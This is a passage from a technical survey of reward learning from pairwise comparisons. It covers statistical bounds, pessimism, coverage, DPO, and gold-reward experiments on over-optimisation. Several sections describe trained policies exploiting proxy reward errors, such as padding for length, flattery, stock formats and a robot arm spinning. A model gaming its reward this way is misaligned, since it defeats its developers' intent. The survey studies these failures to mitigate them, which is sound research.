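Zhu and colleagues prove how close the fitted weights θ̂ come to the true weights θ* when a Bradley–Terry labeler judges n pairs. They measure the distance with Σ itself:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*))

This is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs. Lemma 3.1 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

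‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

where d is the number of features, B limits the length of the weight vector, and C is a constant. The factor γ shrinks exponentially as the permitted range of rewards grows. The small positive number λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the calculation stable when Σ has zero eigenvalues.

The bound goes to zero as n grows if λ shrinks too, but it limits the error only on pairs like those in the data. In the length example, the fitted weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the true weights are (0, 1), so the error is (0.5, −0.5), yet its size as measured by Σ is zero. A validation set collected the same way would not reveal the problem either.

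### A policy misled by one comparison

In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward does badly however large n is. There are four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). A Bradley–Terry labeler compares y₁ with y₂ n − 1 times and y₂ with y₃ once. The learner restricts the weights to a sum of zero and a length of at most 2. For large n, the fitted rewards are approximately:

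| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if y₃ beats y₂ | Fitted reward if y₂ beats y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first weight affects only the comparison of y₂ with y₃, so a single label determines its sign. The better response, y₃, loses that comparison 26.9% of the time. When it does, the policy chooses y₁ instead of y₄ and gets 1 unit less reward. The expected loss is about 0.27 for large n and, by the theorem, at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

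This failure depends on noise. An exact labeler would always pick y₃ over y₂, and the learner would correctly choose y₄. A Bradley–Terry labeler who compared y₂ with y₃ 100 times would also almost never mislead the learner. The theorem therefore shows that a large total number of labels does not protect against having too few in one direction. Unlimited labels on every pair in the data would remove the ambiguity.

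### Pessimism and concentrability

Pessimism means choosing the policy that looks best when uncertain rewards are scored at the low end of their plausible range. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit the weights as usual.
2. Collect all the weights within the distance of θ̂ that Lemma 3.1 allows.
3. Value each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these weights, and choose the policy with the highest such value.

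This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from each policy's fitted reward. The penalty is large if the policy's average features point in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differ. With n = 10,000 in the four-response example, Σ has an entry of 0.0001 for the first feature and 0.9999 for the second. Each penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the corresponding entry, so y₁ and y₂ get about 100 times the penalty of y₄. The learner does not choose y₁ even after the misleading label, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

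Theorem 3.2 gives the general guarantee. The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most the bound from Lemma 3.1, up to a constant, multiplied by

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) · (average features of the best policy − v)‖

This factor is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is small when the comparisons often vary the features that policy relies on. The developer can choose the baseline vector v, since only differences between responses' features matter. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparisons between them never vary the first feature, and without a baseline the coefficient grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), it is at most 1.

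Zhu and colleagues also prove that for problems with a coefficient of up to Λ, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n). Pessimism matches this rate, so a better algorithm using the same comparisons could improve this guarantee only by a constant factor.

Earlier work on learning from fixed datasets often assumed much more. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of assumptions, the strongest of which requires that every action in every situation can occur in the data. A similar one requires the data to cover every policy, and one of the weakest requires them to cover only an optimal policy. Researchers introduced pessimism to make learning possible under this last assumption. If the data do not cover an optimal policy, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee still holds with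 any other policy in its place, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data do cover.

Pessimism adds no information about the reward. In the length example, it would avoid the padded answer, but it would also avoid an unusually accurate short answer, since both break the pattern in the data. Pessimism is also hard to apply to a neural network, for which Zhu and colleagues could not compute the worst case directly. They suggest that keeping the policy close to the reference policy serves a similar purpose.

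### A small reward error can still produce a bad policy

Whether the KL penalty is enough depends on its strength. Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy is a harmful answer with a true reward of −10, and all the others have a reward of 0. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the harmful answer +10. Its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy is 0.02. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the harmful answer 2.2% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 99.8% of the time, and its average true reward is about −10. Low average error on the training distribution does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation shifts the distribution toward responses that the reward model overrates.

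Song and colleagues rule this out with a global coverage condition, which requires that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. They prove that the loss is then at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square reward error. For a language model, C is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so the reference policy gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1 in 2.5 billion. Another policy could give that response every time, so C is at least 2.5 billion.

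Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference policy, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues warn that this is not always enough, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response exponentially more likely.

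Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can do without pessimism when its objective includes a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the KL-regularised objective can't change the probability of a response by more than a factor of e^(1/β) from its value under the reference policy. Data that cover one such policy therefore cover all of them, up to a constant factor, and the learner can use its fitted reward without a pessimistic correction. The number of labels needed for a loss of ε grows only as 1/ε. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose policy has no KL penalty and whose data almost never compare anything with y₃. The factor e^(1/β) is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty is relaxed.

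### Why DPO needs broader coverage

The DPO loss involves only the probabilities of the two compared responses. Song and colleagues show how this can cause a problem, using an example with three responses where the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose the reward implied by the DPO policy is 0.1 too low for both of those. The difference between their rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But with β = 1, both responses have only 90.5% of their ideal probability, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response. With β = 0.1, the third response gets 63%. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be very large.

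Labels that always favour the same response can drive the loser's probability to 0. In a three-response example from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), DPO can then split the remaining probability evenly between the winner and a third response with a reward of 0. To correct this, the paper adds a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses, which shifts probability back to the winner.

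Another remedy is to sample from the policy during training and penalise its divergence from the reference policy on those samples, which requires no new labels. Song and colleagues tested this method, HyPO, on summarising Reddit posts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO and the baseline used the same comparisons, so the gain came from better control of the policy.

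*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers DPO with unlimited data and finds that how the compared responses were generated still matters. It concludes that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

### Fresh labels during training

A developer can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In each round of on-policy DPO, the developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labeled, and updates the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this process alone can improve coverage. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target policy, so the next batch contains more of the responses the target is likely to give, and its labels are more informative.

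In the analysis, C measures how poorly a policy's samples cover the features that vary under the target policy, in the worst case over policies within a given distance of the target. To reach an error of ε, a learner restricted to samples from the initial policy needs on the order of C/ε² labels, while on-policy DPO needs about C · log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000C labels for the restricted learner and 4.6C for on-policy DPO. The proof assumes a Bradley–Terry labeler and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation.

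Fresh labels don't remove the need for what may be a large number of samples at the start, because C appears in both formulas and can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the target. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when the initial policy hardly ever produces the best response, any learner starting from it needs a very large number of samples, with or without fresh labels. On-policy sampling improves coverage only around responses that the policy already gives often enough for someone to label them.

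### What more labels of the same kind can repair

If a direction is rare in the data but not absent, more labels will eventually determine the reward along it. Suppose that in the length example, 99% of pairs still differ by (1, 1), but in the other 1% the longer response is less accurate, with a difference of (1, −1). The eigenvalue of Σ that was zero rises to 0.02. The following table shows how well a Bradley–Terry labeler's choices separate the two weights, and includes two cases where more labels don't help.

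| Data | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length and accuracy rise together in 99% of pairs | difference between the weights known to within 0.23 (standard error) | known to within 0.023 |
| They rise together in all pairs | difference unknown | difference unknown |
| y₂ and y₃ compared once, all other labels on y₁ and y₂ | 27% risk of choosing y₁ | 27% risk of choosing y₁ |

With an exact labeler, only new pairs can add information. In the middle row, one new type of pair would be enough, such as two answers of equal length but different accuracy, which is a reason to choose pairs deliberately. In the last row, the developer could solve the problem with a few dozen labels on the right pair.

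Rare responses are a practical obstacle even where the problem can be solved in theory. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a million responses, 100,000 comparisons have only an 18% chance of including one. Ten million comparisons would include about 20. A developer who already suspects the problem can write one such answer and have it labeled directly.

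## Experiments in which a known reward labels every pair correctly

When a policy trained on human comparisons goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the labelers made mistakes or the labels left something undetermined. Researchers can separate these causes by replacing the labelers with a known, fixed "gold" reward. They score both responses in every pair with the gold reward and always label the higher-scoring one as better, so every label is correct. They then train a second reward model, the proxy, on these labels and optimise a policy against it. Finally, they score the policy's responses with the gold reward to measure how much true reward the policy gained or lost.

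### Gold reward rises and then falls

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

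They optimised the proxies with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

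best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and would fall to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

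Simple random error in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error that varies as much as the gold reward does. Selecting for high proxy scores then also selects for errors that happen to be positive, so the gold reward rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises. The gold reward falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from its training pairs that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is the coverage problem from the previous section, in trained models.

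How the true reward changes during optimisation depends on which responses the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small example that can be solved exactly. When the proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at the start, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger. The true reward falls from the beginning if the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common.

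In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more labels helped only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many labels gave a much better result. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, because the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at large KL budgets for DPO, which has no separate reward model, and for related methods.

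These results do not isolate the effect of missing information in the labels. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model, so some may have been unable to represent the gold reward no matter how many labels they were trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which suggests that size accounts for part of the fall.

### A ceiling on what M comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from their model of independent, normally distributed rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses admissible as answers. The reference policy chooses among these without knowing their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The learner sees M comparisons, on pairs fixed before anyone knows the rewards, and has a KL budget of K. Its average gain over the reference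 policy is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K follows from a general inequality. For any function f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f = t(r − μ) for some positive number t. Under the reference policy, the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normal. Therefore

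t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are admissible for a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of r − μ among the admissible responses that someone compared, or 0 if all of them are below average. The rest takes three steps:

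1. e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(r − μ)) over those responses, so its average is at most 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), and hence at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).
2. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the average of Z is at most the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms gives: average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
3. The best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

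The proof does not depend on the content of the labels, so the ceiling on the gain would be the same whether the labels were noisy or the labeler wrote down the exact reward of every compared response. In this model, the number of responses that have been judged limits the gain.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. With σ = p = 1 and enough KL budget, it is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%. A learner can get reasonably close by using the all-pairs design described earlier on a group of about √(2M) responses. With 600 comparisons, the group has 34 responses, and the best is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000, it has 774 responses, and the best is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

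The formula also suggests using a KL budget near log(pM), because a much smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a much larger one leaves more room for over-optimisation without raising the ceiling.

### Testing the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter labeler

To test whether real reward models follow this pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison website, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and paired them off into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

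To evaluate, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-N for many values of N, and a reweighting of the responses that approximates the KL-regularised policy. For each of ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000, they recorded the highest gain in gold reward that any amount of optimisation achieved. They fitted four curves to the ten results. The table shows the share of variation each curve explains (R²) for four of the ten settings they tested.

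| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, Bradley–Terry, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, Bradley–Terry, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than the number of labels, M, or its square root. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well with exact labels, and log M fits slightly better with noisy ones. For larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits better by a statistically significant but small margin. A small margin is expected, because a √log M curve and a log M curve that agree at 600 and 300,000 labels never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise. The curves would separate only with far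 more data. Going from 300,000 to 300 million labels would add 85% of the original rise under √log M and 111% under log M.

The theorem also applies only loosely to the experiment. None of the responses to the 128 test prompts appeared in the training comparisons. Taken literally, the theorem would allow no gain on them, because it treats the rewards of different responses as independent. The proxies did gain, because they generalise from similar responses, an ability that p represents only roughly. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0, which caps the gain at 4.0 standard deviations. If p were 1, that cap would become the limit at about 1,500 comparisons and the curve would go flat. Data could remain the limiting factor up to 300,000 comparisons only if p were about 0.005 or less.

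Two design choices make the results harder to apply. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so a larger M also meant more varied prompts. They also used the gold reward to find the best amount of optimisation for each proxy, which a developer could not do.

The noisy labels in the table came from a Bradley–Terry labeler that used the same gold scores and judged each pair once. It picked the lower-scoring response in 33.6% of pairs, the rate expected if the two scores typically differed by about 0.7. The reward still grew in much the same way, but the fit was somewhat looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more data. The R² values describe only the shape of the growth, so they cannot be used to determine which kind of label produced the higher reward.

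### Learning the wrong features from correct labels

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the gold reward is the formula that comes with each simulated robot task. The researchers generated 324 runs of each task by taking a skilled policy and replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the formula to label all 52,326 possible pairs of runs for each task without error. The reward model's inputs included every variable in the formula, along with others that had no effect on the reward.

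| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

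The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training runs, states with a high reward happened to have slightly higher speeds, so the reward model assigned some reward to speed, and the policy spun the arm much faster than in any run in the data. In its training runs, the feeding robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. On such runs, "the spoon is further back" predicts the labels about as well as "the spoon is closer to the mouth", and the policy learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Comparing every pair did not help, because the runs contained too few cases in which the two descriptions predict different labels.

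More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% for feeding, but only from 4% to 10% for reaching and from 0% to 1.3% for scratching. In a fourth task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger datasets.

In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model perfect labels, more data, a larger network, and every relevant variable and no irrelevant ones. It still did not learn to reward scratching, which requires the right contact, movement and force all at once. Performance improved sharply when they added one input recording whether the robot had just scratched. The necessary information had already been available to the network, but it had apparently learned simpler features that predicted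 the labels nearly as well. In another test, they hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not see the food either.

The researchers also replaced the exact labeler with a Bradley–Terry labeler. Just under 3% of the labels changed, and the reward model's test accuracy stayed as high as before or higher, but the policies became much worse. In the feeding task, they measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, ignoring harmless changes such as potential shaping. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on states like those in the training runs (0.136, against 0.165 for exact labels), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement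 learning (0.164 against 0.130). Noisy choices can in principle reveal the sizes of reward gaps, but with one label per pair this information did not improve the policies here.

Language models have similar problems with length and flattery. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into two parts. Only one part may predict the reward, and a training penalty removes information about the reward from the other. In their tests on mathematics and dialogue, this made the reward model more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery. But the method has to learn from the comparisons which features matter, so it cannot separate length from quality if the two always rise together.

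### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

Two reward models trained on the same labels may differ where those labels don't determine the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully and writing factually accurate summaries.

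People supplied the comparisons for the first two tasks, and the third used labels on individual examples. The labels were not error-free, but all 25 models for a task learned from the same ones, so labeling mistakes alone cannot explain why the models differ.

The reward models hardly differed in accuracy on test pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time on both tasks. Each model also rated its own picks higher than the other models did, and this gap persisted in larger models. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

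Such disagreement shows where the learned reward is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it to score responses pessimistically. They trained five proxies with different seeds and either took the lowest of their scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward, once with exact labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles beat the average single proxy by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with flipped ones, and neither pessimistic method over-optimised. Both methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation with reinforcement learning. When labels were flipped, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced the reward considerably.

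Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic about ensembles. Theirs also did better than single models, particularly when the members had different pretraining seeds, but the policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained as helpful assistants overused stock formats. Penalising disagreement among the members doesn't correct a mistaken preference for length that they have all learned.

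A reward model's accuracy on test pairs only roughly predicts how well a policy optimized against it will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward, with the others as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently.

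Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor training target. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy usually produces. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/V^(1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the policy's current responses.

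Suppose a policy gives response A half the time, response B half the time, and a better response C almost never. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.99 and 1. Both rank the responses perfectly, but the reward variance is 0.000025 for the first and 0.245 for the second, so the lower bound on training time is about 21 times as high for the first. The choices of a labeler who makes no mistakes fit both models equally well. Razin and colleagues also found in experiments that a proxy can train a better policy than the true reward does, if the proxy separates the policy's usual responses more widely. This advantage is in training speed, and a proxy that separates responses widely but in the wrong order would only lead the policy to a bad response sooner.

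### When the gold reward is itself a model

Robot tasks have a written formula for the reward, but in the language experiments the gold reward is another neural network. Its labels are correct by definition, so the experiments measure how well a learner recovers that one network's scores. Those scores may be easier or harder to recover than human preferences.

Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies from the same family of language models, and they warn that the models' errors may be correlated. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, a policy that exploits this will appear to improve. The gold model was also trained on ordinary responses, while a heavily optimised policy produces unusual ones. A fall in the gold score shows that the gold and proxy scores have diverged, but a person might agree with either. Gao and colleagues add that their setup leaves out another source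 of over-optimisation, the difference between what people choose and what they want.

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of gold model can matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right 79% of the time. They froze this model as the gold judge, had it label pairs of stories, and used the labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. They then had each smaller judge label new pairs of stories written by a policy, and trained the policy on those labels with DPO. Because the gold judge compares stories instead of scoring them, its verdicts may not fit any single reward.

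At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on test pairs more often than the other judges did, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges reached lower peak ratings from the gold judge. In five of the eight, the gap was too large to be explained by chance in the sampled comparisons. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

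This seems to be strong evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs does not carry over to optimisation, though Raychev and colleagues point out that the winning judges may simply share more of the gold judge's preferences. Like the gold judge, the winning judges give verdicts without reasoning, and all of them belong to the Qwen3 family. To check, Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies from two of the settings. It preferred the stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question.

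The stories also repeated one another, which the gold judge's ratings did not reflect. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy at its peak opened with the same line. The judge compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it cannot penalise repetition across prompts.

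## How the choice of pairs changes what can be recovered

In the language-model experiments above, the labeler mostly judged whatever pairs a policy produced. A learner that chooses the pairs itself can get far more information from the same flawless labeler, but it can also get none if it chooses the wrong pairs.

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study how the choice of pairs affects what can be learned when the reward is a weighted sum of m known features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, which fixes the unit of reward in advance. They ask whether the learner can predict the winner of a new pair, and whether it can recover the weights.

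### Predicting every label without learning the weights

In passive learning, the pairs come from a fixed distribution that the learner can't influence. If the labeler is exact, Theorem 1 says that the learner needs on the order of

(m + log(1/δ))/ε

labeled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then predicts the winner correctly in all but a share ε of new pairs from the same distribution. For 10 features, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 1,300 pairs, up to a constant factor.

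A learner can predict labels well without estimating the weights well. In the counterexample for Theorem 8, one response in every pair is higher on all features, and it always wins because no weight is negative. The learner can therefore predict every label without having seen any, and it learns nothing about the weights from any number of labels. It cannot distinguish weights of (1, 0) from weights of (0, 1), so its estimate must be at least 0.71 away from one of them.

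A Bradley–Terry labeler could help here if the feature differences vary. Suppose the better option leads by (1, 0.1) in some pairs and by (0.1, 1) in others. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the labeler picks the better option 71.3% of the time in the first kind of pair and 54.7% in the second. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), it does so 63.4% of the time in both. Ge and colleagues conclude that noise of a known form can make the weights easier to learn.

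The same noise can make predictions harder. If every pair has a reward gap of 0.01, the Bradley–Terry labeler picks the better response 50.25% of the time, and the learner needs about 108,000 labels to identify which response is better with 95% confidence. With an exact labeler, one label is enough. Because gaps can be arbitrarily small, no learner can predict efficiently on every distribution (Theorem 2). But all mistakes count equally in the theorem, and a mistake on one of these pairs loses only 0.01 in reward.

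### Finding a weight by bisection

In active learning, the learner chooses each pair after seeing the earlier answers. Take two features with weights w and 1 − w. To test whether w exceeds a threshold t, the learner asks for a comparison between response A, with features (1 − t, 0), and response B, with features (0, t). The difference in reward is

w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t

so an exact labeler picks A if w is above t and B if it is below. The learner starts with t = 0.5 and then always tests the middle of the remaining interval. If the true weight is 0.7, the first four questions go as follows:

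| Threshold | Features of A | Features of B | Winner | What the learner knows about w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | A | between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.75) | B | between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | (0.375, 0) | (0, 0.625) | A | between 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | (0.3125, 0) | (0, 0.6875) | A | between 0.6875 and 0.75 |

Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow w to an interval 1/1024 wide. If the thresholds were random instead, the interval after n answers would be about 2/n wide on average, so the same precision would take about 2,000 answers.

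Ge and colleagues' algorithm extends this to m features by bisecting the set of possible weights along m − 1 directions, one at a time. Theorem 9 shows that it finds the weights to within ε after on the order of m · log(√m/ε) exact answers. For 100 features and an error of 0.01, that is roughly 1,000 answers.

With a Bradley–Terry labeler, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. This takes many labels because bisection soon reaches pairs that are almost tied. Ge and colleagues' formula for the number of labels contains the factor 1/(σ(ε/√(m − 1)) − ½)², which for small ε is about 16(m − 1)/ε². The number of labels therefore grows with 1/ε², as it does in Zhu and colleagues' bound for passive data that cover every direction. The formula doesn't support Ge and colleagues' conclusion that their method still needs far fewer labels than passive learning, because the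 large saving occurs only with exact labels.

The algorithm also requires responses with exactly the features it specifies. Nobody knows how to write a response whose accuracy feature is exactly 0.3125, for example, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that inverting the map from responses to features is a practical obstacle.

### How an order can reveal sizes

Exact labels reveal only the order of rewards, yet the bisection recovers w, the value of one feature relative to the other. The extra information comes from assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The cube of the reward would fit the same labels, but it is not a weighted sum of the same features, so a learner that accepts only weighted sums can rule it out.

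In the repair example, exact comparisons of the broken (A), partly working (B) and fully working (C) programs could not distinguish rewards of (0, 1, 10) from (0, 9, 10). Now suppose each program can also come with documentation, which always adds 5 to the reward.

| Comparison | Winner if the rewards are (0, 1, 10) | Winner if the rewards are (0, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A with documentation, or B without | A with documentation (5 against 1) | B without (9 against 5) |
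| B with documentation, or C without | C without (10 against 6) | B with documentation (14 against 10) |

The learner can use documentation to compare the gap between A and B with the gap between B and C, without knowing that documentation is worth 5. If the answers are those in the middle column, documentation is worth more than the first gap and less than the second. The second gap is therefore larger, so at even odds the rewrite is better than the patch.

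The economist Gérard Debreu worked out the general theory in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another version, called conjoint measurement, in 1964. If the attributes vary finely enough and the order meets certain conditions, a sum of contributions, one from each attribute, reproduces the order. The order then determines these contributions except for each attribute's zero point and a unit they all share.

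One condition for the reward to be a sum over attributes is that the better level of an attribute never depends on the levels of the others. With only two attributes, trade-offs must also be consistent with each other. If (a₁, b₂) is better than (a₂, b₁), and (a₂, b₃) is better than (a₃, b₂), then (a₁, b₃) must be better than (a₃, b₁). A sum always meets this condition, because adding the first two inequalities gives the third.

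### Correct answers, wrong sizes

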